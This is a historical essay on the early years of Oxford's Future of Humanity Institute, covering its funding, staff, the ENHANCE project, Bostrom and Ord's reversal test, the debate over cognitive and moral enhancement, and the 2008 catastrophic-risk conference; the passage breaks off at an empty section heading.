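James Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and grew rich in the computer business. He wrote more than a hundred books, including a Pulitzer-nominated one on how computers would change the world, and lived on his own island in Bermuda. In *Oxford tackles the future*, a *Physics Today* article, Guinnessy (2005) reported that Martin thought university researchers had become too specialised. According to The Independent, he wanted scholars to study the human effects of problems such as climate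 change and extreme inequality between countries, and to educate the public about them.

In June 2005 Martin endowed the James Martin 21st Century School at Oxford, which later became the Oxford Martin School. Guinnessy put the gift at £60 million, or $100 million. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, puts it at more than £70 million and says it was the largest the university had received. Exchange rates probably explain the difference, since the Oxford Martin School reports the endowment as $100 million. When Martin pledged another $50 million in early 2009, the pound had fallen to about $1.40, which made $100 million worth just over £70 million.

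Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that Martin intended to pay for research on the future. Savulescu, a philosopher, directed Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which raises money from donors.

People at the institute used to trace the grant to a dinner. Oxford liked to seat its biggest donors beside interesting academics, and in the version that Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom sat next to Martin and supposedly captivated him by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough reasonably calls this lore, since Martin died in 2013, Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. Savulescu's tip and the approach to the development office explain the grant well enough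 without the dinner.

Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, writes in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the most surprising thing about the institute is that it ever started. Academic funders like a subject to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the institute's subject had none of these. Martin could ignore this because he was spending his own money. He regarded the twenty-first century as a "make or break century", and he argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford.

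### The 21st Century School

*New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes the School's hub as a director, a small administrative staff and about ten fellows. Its spokes were research institutes, each with its own subject. Martin's endowment was to provide £3 million a year, and nearly all the institutes received three years of funding based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives.

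Most of these subjects were specific. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield led an institute on the future of the mind, Sarah Harper led one on ageing, and Diana Liverman led one on environmental change. Sandberg says FHI's job was to look for the long-term, overarching issues. So Harper's institute would study how an older population affects pensions, while Bostrom's could study what would happen to society if people stopped ageing, or whether humanity would survive.

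"Overarching" referred only to the subject, and Bostrom had no authority over the other institutes. The James Martin Institute for Science and Civilisation, which Martin had funded before he endowed the School, had the task of pulling their work together and was exempt from the three-year limit. Bostrom received what Ough calls a seed grant, enough for a few people for three years.

The requirement for clearly defined objectives was awkward for a group that did not yet know which of its questions anyone could answer. In the institute's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom said it had "an opportunistic research agenda". Its staff would choose questions that were open to analysis and whose answers would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. The School seems to have accepted this, because it extended the grant. But under Ian Goldin, who became its director that September,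 the School pressed its institutes on the "so what?" question, meaning how their research could change anything outside the university. Sandberg remembers this as helpful, because the School would pay for policy work anywhere in the world if a group had a good answer.

A university press officer told Guinnessy that the School was virtual "in a way", with no real central base. FHI was therefore based in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

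### Littlegate House

The Uehiro Centre, founded in 2003, works on practical ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular decisions, in medicine and elsewhere. For years FHI grew up "inside and alongside" it, in Sandberg's words. The two shared offices in Littlegate House, a maze-like building on St Ebbe's Street that the university let small research groups use. Sandberg says both groups understood practical ethics to include global policy and the interests of future generations as well as decisions about individual patients. FHI's topics were usually more futuristic.

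Savulescu also directed a programme in Martin's School on the ethics of the new biosciences. His group and Bostrom's both worked in Littlegate House, where a visitor could easily have missed the division between them. In October 2006 the two groups held a joint workshop to start collaborations and celebrate their first few months.

The faculty helped choose the staff. Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, already knew Bostrom from the Extropian email list. At his interview in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience to the philosophers and told them he could also design websites. He started in January 2006. He and Bostrom both lodged with Derek Parfit, the author of *Reasons and Persons*.

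Besides the director, the institute had three salaried researchers in these years, by Sandberg's count. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* names four people who had joined by the end of 2006:

- Anders Sandberg, in January, to work on cognitive enhancement.
- Rebecca Roache, during the year, on the ethics of human enhancement and new technology.
- Rafaela Hillerbrand, in December, on decisions under risk and uncertainty.
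- Nicholas Shackel, in December, on theoretical ethics.

Sandberg's own position may explain the mismatch. He worked at FHI, but his contract was at first with the Uehiro Centre. His CV, published by the conference organiser European Forum Alpbach, lists him at the Uehiro Centre in 2006 and 2007 and as an FHI research fellow only from 2007.

Researchers had temporary contracts and worked in an ugly building, but they did no teaching, and Bostrom tried to spare them the more tedious parts of university life. He told Ough that he had looked for "brainpower especially", and a willingness to work where no clear method existed.

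### The ENHANCE project

The institute's first major project, ENHANCE, studied human enhancement and ran from 2006 to 2008. The European Union funded it through the Sixth Framework Programme, its research budget for those years, under a heading for work on ethical issues. According to CORDIS, the project started from the premise that treatments for the sick can also make healthy people think better, feel happier, live longer or run faster. It was meant to document such techniques, evaluate them philosophically and socially, help policymakers, and inform the public.

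Ruud ter Meulen of the Centre for Ethics in Medicine at Bristol coordinated ENHANCE, which covered cognition, mood, sport and life extension. At Oxford, the institute and the Uehiro Centre shared the work on cognition, which Sandberg called "my part" in a post on his blog, *Enhancement Project Website* (Anders3, 2006). The Stockholm Bioethics Centre handled physical performance. Researchers from Bristol, Oxford, Maastricht and Vita-Salute University in Milan attended its workshop in March 2007, and these four universities and Stockholm appear to have been the core of the project.

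The programme in Stockholm Bioethics Centre's *Enhancing Physical Capacities* (2007) shows that this research was ordinary bioethics. Philosophers and sports scholars discussed whether a gene therapy that repairs an athlete's injury counts as medicine, how the risks of genetic doping compare with those of older doping methods, and whether enhancing sportswomen would promote equality between the sexes. The organisers planned to have officials explain the policy implications on the last morning. In its press release, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, the Centre promised that the results would "crystallize in policy directives" for EU member states. The programme lists Bostrom among the participants, but misnames the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed, as the "Institute for Studies on the Future of Humanity".

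Under a grant like this, researchers agree to produce "deliverables", such as reports and events. Sandberg built the project's website and helped to organise workshops on cognition in May 2006 and March 2007. In three reports, Sandberg (2007) defined enhancement and reviewed the available technologies and the ethical topics. The collaboration also led to a book, *Enhancing Human Capacities* (2011), which Savulescu and ter Meulen edited with Guy Kahane, another Oxford philosopher. Most of its chapters came from ENHANCE, according to the editors' biographies on the website of Akademibokhandeln, a Swedish bookseller.

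Sandberg recalls that the Oxford group wanted to produce the deliverables while also creating "a protected space" for the questions that interested them. Salaries made this possible, because an EU grant pays a researcher by the month, and any time left after the reports are done can go to questions that no funder has asked about. Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 contains no EU share for ENHANCE, so the money probably never passed through FHI's accounts. It more likely went to the Uehiro Centre, which would fit the CV. In that case, FHI would have gained a researcher's time without paying for all of it.

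The group wanted room for work such as the study of whole brain emulation, which means copying a mind into a computer by scanning the brain in detail. In May 2007 the institute held a two-day meeting of experts in neuroscience and computing to discuss whether this was possible. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a "roadmap" of the technical advances it would require. An ordinary ethics panel would have had trouble finding referees for that proposal. The subject has remained small, though some of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023 and found that several of their speculative ideas had become practical.

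Sandberg wrote his account in 2024, after the institute had moved on to other subjects, so hindsight may make enhancement look more like a day job than it was. The Future of Humanity Institute's first web page, which went up before ENHANCE began, listed four research programmes, two of them about enhancement. Sandberg kept working in neuroethics after the institute had largely dropped the topic. It seems more likely that the EU paid the group for work it partly wanted to do anyway, and that the deliverables were the unwelcome part.

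### Output and money

The institute reported publishing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. That total of 88, nearly one a week, excludes 32 papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations, which the institute counted separately.

That is a remarkable rate for a director and three researchers, two of whom seem to have arrived more than halfway through the period, though the total probably includes work by associates and colleagues next door. The publications covered a wide range of subjects. Rice's timeline lists a 2007 volume of essays on Wittgenstein, co-edited by Kahane, as an institute publication, although it has little to do with the institute's subject. Sandberg acknowledges that a fair amount of the early output may have served the terms of a grant more than the institute's purpose, and that this caused some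 concern about a lack of focus.

Several publications from these years became standard references, including a short paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark on the chance of a cosmic disaster and one by Bostrom and Toby Ord on bias in the debate over human enhancement. Peter Taylor, a research associate, also started the Lighthill Risk Network to connect insurers with scientists who understood particular hazards.

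The Martin School gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, including extensions to the first grant. This was roughly £200,000 a year, or about a fifteenth of the £3 million that Martin's endowment was to yield annually. It covered a small staff with little to spare. Three private philanthropists and a foundation also donated in 2008 and 2009, but large, unrestricted gifts came only later.

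### The price of being legible

The shortage of money affected what the institute's members wrote. Sandberg says they felt strong pressure to produce "academically legible" papers, which scholars in established fields could recognise as a familiar kind of work. They sometimes took up less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the departments around them.

The same pressure affected hiring. Appointment panels included faculty from outside the institute, and a candidate's work had to make sense to them. A philosopher with several articles on the ethics of memory drugs could easily satisfy such a panel. Someone who proposed to estimate the chance that civilisation would recover from a collapse had no obvious journal to publish in and few experts who could write references.

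Someone speaking for the institute described the trap this created in a comment that Sandberg quotes. Without unrestricted gifts, the staff had to chase academic grants, which obliged them to do less important work. A private donor might then conclude from that work that the institute didn't deserve a gift.

Sandberg treats legibility almost entirely as a drawback, which is a little one-sided. By 2011 the institute's most-cited article was a conventional paper by Bostrom and Sandberg on the methods, ethics and regulation of cognitive enhancement. Their earlier review of the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2006), had opened by calling cognitive enhancement "a major topic in bioethics", so the article had a ready audience. Research on extinction had hardly any specialists who could catch its mistakes, and writing for referees in philosophy, physics or risk analysis exposed the institute's arguments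 to people who had no stake in its success. The need for legibility did the most harm to questions that fell outside every existing discipline.

### Overcoming Bias

The staff had one place to write without referees, a group blog called *Overcoming Bias*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate of the institute, started it on 20 November 2006 with the institute's support. It was mainly about why people hold false beliefs and how they might reason better, which mattered to people trying to think about disasters that had never happened. The posts also covered forecasting and many other subjects.

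An early version of the blog lists 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Shackel and Kahane, alongside economists, other philosophers and people with no academic post. One of those without a post was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who had left school early and become convinced that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Oxford would probably not have hired him, but on the blog he wrote alongside people with doctorates, and readers could judge the posts for themselves. Ough thinks these ideas entered academia with Yudkowsky's later joint paper with Bostrom, but by then the two had been sharing a blog for years.

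Contributors also used the blog to publish ideas they had not yet worked out. On 1 January 2009 Bostrom used it to propose a "parliamentary model" for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates then bargain and vote on what to do. Someone who leans towards utilitarianism but gives some credence to a theory of rights would let the rights delegates win on the matters they care about most. Bostrom said that he and Ord were writing a paper on the model. Nine years later Rice could find no published version, so the blog post had to serve instead.

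In February 2009 a new forum, LessWrong, grew out of the blog with the institute's sponsorship, and *Overcoming Bias* later became Hanson's personal site.

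## How the Oxford institute's aims differed from bioethics and biopolitics

Bostrom announced the Future of Humanity Institute on his own web page while its official website was under construction. He wrote that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects" and promised that it would supply "an essential background that is missing from contemporary bioethical and biopolitical discussions". He expected both fields to carry on with their own work.

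### The statements of aim

Bostrom divided the research into four programmes and described each as a list of questions. For the programme on global catastrophic risks, he asked what most threatens the survival of the species, how probable such disasters are, how to study them, and whether there are cheap ways to reduce the risks. "Maximizing human potential" covered the use of medicine and technology to improve thinking, mood, healthy lifespan and reproductive choices, and how to predict whether an intervention would improve people's lives. Another programme, on the ethics and public perception of enhancement, covered why people approve or disapprove of such changes and whether bias affects their judgement.

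The fourth programme dealt with radical technologies such as AI and atom-by-atom manufacturing. It also covered abstract puzzles, including the doomsday argument and the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so many planets. A bioethics centre could have run the two enhancement programmes unchanged, but it would have had little reason to study the Fermi paradox.

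The short mission statement became vaguer over the next three years, as the versions Sandberg collected show. In October 2005 the institute aimed at "understanding and evaluating" humanity's prospects, and planned to study how technology might "change human beings". By October 2007 it was pursuing "big picture questions for humanity" and asking how people could respond to radical change. A year later its mission was to bring "excellent scholarship" to those questions, a version Sandberg calls blander. None of these statements mentions extinction or catastrophe, so anyone who read only the mission statement would have had trouble guessing what the staff worked on.

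Bostrom was more specific in his welcome speech at the institute's opening. He named three streams of work, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. The same subjects appear in the description of the Oxford Martin School's *Understanding the future of humanity*, a filmed interview from February 2008.

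The staff also chose topics in an unusual way. The first progress report, of April 2006, called the agenda "opportunistic". Sandberg explains that in practice this meant the group regularly discussed its priorities and accepted that it should leave many worthy subjects to other people or to a later time. It looked for subjects where a little more work would make the most difference, which often meant subjects that hardly anyone else was studying. Bioethicists had less freedom to choose this way, because a hospital with a patient on a ventilator needs advice about ventilators even if many scholars have already written about them.

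### What Bostrom thought ethicists had missed

In a short piece, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom asked readers to imagine playing a part in a coming technological revolution, perhaps as an inventor, a regulator or a voter. If they looked in books on applied ethics for advice on how to act responsibly, they would find a great deal about war, abortion, euthanasia and doctor-patient relations, but almost nothing about their own position. Bostrom found this strange, because technological revolutions can affect billions of people for hundreds or even thousands of years.

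Bostrom suggested testing present-day ethical methods on past revolutions, such as farming and printing. Farming at first left people worse fed than hunting and gathering had, but it allowed much larger populations and faster invention. An ethics panel that judged it by the health of the first farmers would probably have advised against it. Printing spread the Bible and, a few centuries later, *Mein Kampf*. Bostrom thought such exercises might make ethicists more modest about prediction and help them notice effects they usually overlook, such as changes in military power, population size, and which further inventions become possible.

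*Technological revolutions* (Bostrom 2007) set out three difficulties at greater length. Nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of a technological revolution. It is unclear how much any person or government can do to bring one about or stop it. A revolution may also change culture, perhaps even human nature, so the people who live with the results may judge them by different standards from those who made the choice. The paper appeared in a volume that Savulescu edited for the Uehiro Centre, so its first readers included the practical ethicists Bostrom was criticising.

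Bostrom slightly overstated how little had been written about humanity's survival. Hans Jonas, a philosopher and an early fellow of the Hastings Center, had argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology gives people power over whether humanity continues, and therefore a duty to make sure that it does. Jonas advised people to give more weight to gloomy forecasts than to hopeful ones and did not try to work out how likely either was, whereas Bostrom wanted to estimate the probabilities.

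### A drug for learning

Bostrom did not think that anyone had yet developed a good drug to help healthy people learn and remember. In a July 2009 interview with the Oxford Alumni Magazine, he said that coffee, Ritalin and modafinil give some people short-term benefits, mainly by making it easier to concentrate. He expected the memory drugs then in trials to improve some mental abilities while weakening others.

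A bioethicist assessing a drug that enhances cognition would probably begin with safety and then consider consent. A patient with Alzheimer's disease may reasonably accept side effects in return for a better memory, but a healthy student has no illness to weigh against them. An adult can agree to take the drug, but a junior surgeon has less of a choice if the hospital expects staff to take it on night shifts, and a ten-year-old with ambitious parents has hardly any. The drug would also raise a question of fairness if only rich families could afford it.

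The concern about authenticity, which is harder to define, is that what people achieve with the drug, or even who they become, might not really be their own. A student who learns Greek through years of effort also acquires patience, and may feel that a pill would have given her the Greek without the patience. The President's Council on Bioethics had emphasized such concerns.

Bostrom gave the Oxford Alumni Magazine fairly conventional liberal answers. He said that education also widens inequality, since the rich can buy more of it, and that governments respond by subsidising it. If an effective drug were expensive, the state could give it to people who couldn't afford it, and this might cost less than another year of schooling. He also distinguished goods that remain useful when everyone has them from "positional" goods, which are valuable only because other people have less. A better memory,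 for example, would help a doctor even if every other doctor had one too. Doping in sport is positional because the number of medals is fixed, so he saw no ethical reason to promote it.

Nothing discussed up to this point in the interview required a new institute. The interviewer then suggested that radical enhancement might protect humanity against growing dangers. Bostrom replied that it could either reduce or increase those dangers, and that his staff were trying to find out which.

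### The reversal test

Many people feel uneasy about raising human intelligence but find it hard to say what would go wrong. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) set aside worries about side effects and price by supposing that a safe and affordable method already exists. They suspect that much of the remaining unease comes from status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way.

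Psychologists and economists had good evidence of this bias. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group the chance to swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. If they had chosen by taste alone, about half of all the students would have swapped.

The reversal test checks for the same bias in judgements about policy. Applied to the learning drug, it goes like this:

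1. Someone thinks that a small rise in average cognitive ability would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask that person about a small fall, such as lead in the drinking water would cause. Almost everyone thinks that this would be bad too.
3. The person must now believe that the present average is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above it and just below it.
4. Only a few of the many possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were one of them. The person therefore owes an explanation, and without one it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

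People who oppose a change in either direction can sometimes explain why. A railway company, for example, would lose by making its track slightly wider or slightly narrower, because its trains fit the present gauge. Bostrom and Ord allowed for such cases, and LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes their statement that "in many cases" people can meet the challenge. The test therefore requires opponents of both changes to give a reason, but it doesn't show that either change is good.

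They also proposed a stronger version, the double reversal test. In this version, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slowly make everyone less intelligent. Nobody can remove it, so the government gives people a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later the chemical starts to disappear by itself, and people are about to become more intelligent than they were at the start. Most people would say they should not undo the therapy to prevent this. But then it is hard to see why raising intelligence to the same level would have been a mistake if there had been no chemical.

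From all this Bostrom and Ord concluded that the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement, meaning the case based on its results, is "very strong".

Clarke (2016) argues that cautious people can meet the burden of proof with a reason that Bostrom and Ord did not consider, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed. The test also has little force against someone who objects to the means. A person who thinks that a pill makes learning less authentic can still agree that the present average level of intelligence is too low. And since the test compares the present level with levels close to it, it supports a modest drug much better than it supports redesigning the brain.

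Evolution might also have set human intelligence at a good level. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg turned this possibility into a test that anyone proposing an enhancement should explain why humans have not already evolved to have it. One good answer is that conditions have changed. The brain uses a lot of energy, so a drug that made it work harder and burn a few hundred extra calories a day would have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer when food was scarce, but might suit an office worker. A proposal with no good answer probably has a hidden drawback.

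### Would a smarter population be safer?

Bostrom told the Oxford Alumni Magazine that cleverer people would be better at foreseeing threats and working out how to counter them, but that they might also develop dangerous technologies sooner.

Whether a drug that speeds up research lowers the total risk to humanity depends partly on where the danger comes from. Asteroids arrive at the same rate however fast science moves, so faster research shortens the period in which humanity has no defence against them and lowers the total risk. But with an engineered virus, research creates the danger as well as the vaccine. If the drug speeds up both equally, people face the same problem earlier, perhaps with institutions that have had less time to prepare. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom similarly distinguished risks that build up while people remain in a certain state from risks that come from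 taking a particular step.

In 2008 the philosophers Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, who often wrote together, argued that faster progress would be dangerous. Their paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement*, appeared in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. Savulescu worked in the same building as Bostrom and had been among the best-known defenders of enhancement.

Persson and Savulescu began by observing that it is generally easier to do harm than good. A driver can kill several people in a minute, but hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many so quickly. Science makes this worse by increasing the harm one person can do and giving more people the means to do it. In the mid-twentieth century only a few governments could have destroyed civilisation, but biological weapons could eventually put that power within reach of a great many individuals.

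Only a few of those people would have to want to use it. The world had about 6.7 billion people in 2008, so if one in ten million would cause a catastrophe given the means, 670 people would. A drug that improves learning would speed up the science without changing their motives. Persson and Savulescu concluded that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice, brought about with drugs or genetic changes if these turn out to work. Gordon and Ragonese write in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that, on this argument, people have at least one good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement if safe moral enhancement is a long way off.

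This also suggests how someone might pass the reversal test. Nuclear weapons already exist, and a less intelligent population would be worse at keeping them safe, so a fall in intelligence would be dangerous. A rise would also be dangerous if it gave more people access to more destructive weapons. Someone who believes both has a reason to prefer the present level, although that reason depends on facts about weapons and research that nobody has measured.

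The most direct reply to Persson and Savulescu is that moral enhancement also needs science. They admitted that making people kinder with drugs would take far more research. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, points out that cognitive enhancement would probably help to produce that research, so holding back cognitive enhancement could delay the remedy they wanted. The philosopher John Harris objected that their proposal would also slow down discoveries that save lives, and Gordon and Ragonese extend this objection to discoveries about moral enhancement.

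Harris also objected that people who cannot choose to do wrong are not really good. That may be true, but it seems a weak reason to accept the end of civilisation. Moral enhancement also has a practical problem that seems more serious. If it were voluntary, the 670 people who most needed it would be the least likely to sign up. Persson and Savulescu recognised this, and thought that if a safe treatment ever existed it should be compulsory, like education. But even a compulsory programme that reached 99 percent of those people and always worked would miss six or seven of them, and one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments would still need to secure laboratories and control dangerous materials, which they can do before any such treatment exists.

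Fenton's reply appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, so by 2010 a leading bioethics journal was publishing arguments about whether a learning drug might help to destroy humanity. Bostrom had claimed that bioethics lacked this kind of question, but it entered the field within a few years, and an Oxford bioethicist did much to introduce it.

### Six points of comparison

Sandberg counts the institute's work as practical ethics, and a good deal of it was close to ordinary bioethics. Bostrom's website lists papers on extinction alongside several on enhancement that appeared in bioethics books and journals. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published his fable about a dragon that represents ageing and eats thousands of people every day. In 2008 Sandberg and Savulescu wrote about drugs that might help couples stay in love, a subject with no obvious bearing on estimates of the chance of human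 extinction.

The contrast is therefore between typical work in bioethics and the work that FHI added to it. For the learning drug, it looks roughly like this:

| | Bioethics | What FHI added |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests are at stake | People who take the drug and those who compete with them | Everyone, including people who may live centuries from now |
| Time horizon | A clinical trial, a lifetime, perhaps the next generation | Centuries or longer |
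| Who must decide | Patients, parents, doctors, ethics committees and regulators | Research funders and governments, sometimes all governments together |
| What counts as evidence | Trials, cases, law and moral judgement | Probability, history, and the limits that physics sets on technology |
| Which disciplines take part | Medicine, law, philosophy, theology and social science | Mathematics, physics, neuroscience, computing and economics |
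| What the work produces | Guidelines and advice on decisions | Concepts, estimates of risk and priorities for research |

The institute differed in kind from bioethics over whose interests count. Suppose that the drug is safe, fairly distributed and popular, but that by speeding up research it adds one in a million to the yearly chance that an engineered virus kills everyone. With 6.7 billion people alive, the expected loss is 6,700 lives a year. A drug regulator would take that many deaths very seriously if they appeared in a trial, but these would not, and almost all of the people at risk would never have taken the drug. Bioethicists could add these deaths to the calculation without giving up any principle. They would still have to decide whether the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the deaths it would involve, and Potter was one of the few people in bioethics who had valued the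 survival of the species in its own right.

The time horizons differed less than they appear to in the table. Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future*, observes that bioethicists had been discussing possible biotechnologies for more than a decade, including ways to choose the genes of future children, although few had become usable. A bioethicist writing about designer babies in 2004 was speculating about 2050, as Bostrom was. FHI looked further ahead, but this was mostly a difference of emphasis.

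Bostrom (2009) argued in *The Future of Humanity* that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future. He gave the example of a traveller who might be anywhere an hour after setting out but will certainly have arrived after five. Similarly, it may be easier to say which technologies people will eventually have than which ones they will have in ten years. He conjectured that, if research never stops, people will sooner or later gain every important capability that technology can provide, and he described ways in which this could turn out to be false.

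If the conjecture is even roughly right, it changes who must decide. A regulator who refuses to license the learning drug protects patients in one country, but may only delay the drug's arrival in the world. In an interview with the writer Mark Vernon (*Nick Bostrum interview*, reposted as Vernon 2007), Bostrom said that good advice depends on who receives it. He might tell a benevolent world government to give up new military technology, but he would not tell a single democracy to stop its military research while other countries continued. Bioethicists faced a mild version of this problem whenever patients travelled abroad for a banned treatment. Bostrom was content to leave decisions about the drug itself to the usual deciders, and most genetic choices to parents. The difference from bioethics was again one of emphasis, except when a technology became dangerous to everyone, because no individual's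 consent could then settle the matter.

The fields differed more sharply in the evidence they could gather. A company can test a drug on a thousand volunteers, and a committee can study the results. Nobody can run a trial on whether a cleverer world would destroy itself, and nobody would survive to record that outcome. Some scholars concluded that people should stop trying to predict such things. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote on science policy, argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, healthy institutions and a capacity to learn from experience, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom answered that each of these depends on prediction. A lesson from the past is useful only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way, and somebody has to predict which institutions will stay healthy.

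He is right about that, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict well enough to advise a government about a drug. Bostrom himself claimed only that people know too little to pick out a single future but enough to call some forecasts less reasonable than others. This standard of evidence is lower than a medical journal's, but the institute had to accept it to study its subject at all.

The institute wanted a wider mix of disciplines than it could get. According to Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, its researchers used "the tools of mathematics, philosophy, and science". But it belonged to a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines based elsewhere in the university. Bioethics had always mixed disciplines too, bringing in doctors and lawyers. FHI brought in physicists and computer scientists instead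 because its subject was different.

The two fields also overlapped in what they produced. ENHANCE, the European project on human enhancement, was supposed to help policymakers, as a national ethics council's report would. When the Oxford Alumni Magazine asked what Oxford could contribute to the big questions, Bostrom mentioned careful studies of particular points and better methods. He also hoped to encourage clear thinking on subjects that universities had left to "retired physicists", journalists, gurus and "assorted crackpots". An ethics committee would not list that among its outputs, and it must decide by a set date, whereas Bostrom could leave a question open, as he did with the drug's effect on catastrophic risk.

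FHI's staff also expected to move on from subjects. Sandberg describes a habit of finding a neglected topic, showing that research on it could make progress, and leaving it to others once it was established. FHI left enhancement to others around 2010. Academics and the public were still interested, but the debate had settled into fixed positions, and enhancement's likely effects over the next few years looked small beside those of catastrophic risk and AI. A bioethics centre would have had no reason to drop a subject that was still bringing in papers, grants and invitations, but FHI had one because it had taken up enhancement as part of a larger question about humanity's future.

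### Taking sides over human biology

Hughes used "biopolitics" to mean the contest over whether to alter human biology, where the main question is which side should win. *Human enhancement ethics* (2008), Savulescu and Bostrom's introduction to a book of essays by moral philosophers, describes a "biopolitical fault line" between transhumanists and bioconservatives, with various groups trying to find a position in between.

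A transhumanist campaigner would want the learning drug to be legal, and a bioconservative would want to restrict it. Either could take that position without knowing whether the drug would make a catastrophe more likely. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had committed to investigating that question, even though the answer might have embarrassed its director, Nick Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In 2009 Bostrom volunteered that radical enhancement could create new dangers, a point that a campaigner might have preferred to omit.

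He spoke as an advocate, and as the institute's director, when he told Vernon that the "deathist assumption", the idea that ageing and death are natural and therefore good, had once been harmless but now held back research that could save lives. The programme on attitudes to enhancement also set out to look for bias, and its best-known paper describes a bias that affects opponents of enhancement far more than supporters. *The Wisdom of Nature* partly corrects this imbalance, since its test puts the burden on people who want to change something.

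Bostrom's opponents still treated him as a scholar they could argue with. The President's Council on Bioethics included an essay of his in a 2008 volume on human dignity. The paper on technological revolutions first appeared in a book co-edited by Nigel Cameron, a bioethicist who had campaigned against human cloning. Bostrom and Hughes had a separate think tank for promoting policies, so FHI did not need to lobby for the drug. Even so, Sandberg says the institute's approach favoured "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". At a strategy meeting in 2011, the staff agreed that FHI was mainly about improving the future of humanity, and three years later they noted that perhaps they should add "understanding" to that description.

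Foucault's older sense of biopolitics, the government of populations as living beings, fits one part of the institute's work well. Bostrom discussed average intelligence, lead in the water supply, and the return a state might get on free learning pills compared with an extra year of school. Public health officials think about vaccination in much the same way. Bioethicists typically started from the individual patient's right to refuse, which is easier to forget when thinking about whole populations.

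Outsiders usually judged the institute by the part of its work they had encountered. The introduction to *Existential Risk (Interview)*, an interview with Bostrom in the first volume of the philosophy journal Collapse, included "biotechnical modification" among the existential risks that FHI studied, although the institute's founding page had treated it mainly as a way to improve people's lives. When the institute closed in 2024, *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors*, in the bioethics newsletter BioEdge, called it a powerhouse of "controversial bioethical ideas". *Training Transhumanists at Oxford University*, an essay from the University of Notre Dame's Nanovic Institute, treats FHI and the Uehiro Centre together as promoters of radical enhancement. The last two descriptions fit FHI's papers of 2006 to 2009 fairly well, but they leave out its work on catastrophe.

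The sociologist Steve Fuller, who is sympathetic to transhumanism, had the opposite complaint. Writing for the IEET, the think tank Bostrom and Hughes had founded, he called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat to prevent and leaves out the opportunities that might come with it. Fuller's criticism fits the tone of the work on extinction, but Bostrom also counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster.

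## 2008: a conference, a book and a survey set the range of problems

From 17 to 20 July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference of 21 lectures at Oxford's Saïd Business School for people who studied very different disasters. Baum (2009) observed in a review for *Risk Analysis* that, until then, separate research communities had mostly studied each danger on its own. The opening evening was also the launch party for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom had edited with Milan Cirkovic, an astronomer from Belgrade. The two had been planning it since Cirkovic visited Oxford in 2004, a year before the institute was founded.

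*Lecture Abstracts* (2008) covers an unusual mix of subjects. Astronomers described comets and exploding stars, a virologist described the 1918 influenza, an insurance expert explained how insurers model extreme losses, and two terrorism specialists discussed stolen nuclear weapons. No lecture dealt with medical ethics, although the institute's European project on human enhancement was just ending.

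Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, explained why rare disasters might need separate study. Societies often learn to manage shared problems such as overfishing, because the damage is visible and they get many chances to try remedies. With an extreme catastrophe, they get little warning and no chance to practise responding. Wiener called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons".

Some speakers were wary of the subject. Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who directed another of James Martin's institutes, compared modern fears of catastrophe with medieval prophecies and Melanesian cargo cults. Such prophecies usually come with a demand that people change how they live, and Rayner thought scientific predictions of catastrophe did too. That is a good reason to check the predictions carefully, though it doesn't make them false.

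Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. A second meeting followed in California that November. Sandberg was the opening speaker, and Hughes and Bostrom's think tank, the IEET, was one of the sponsors.

### A loose definition

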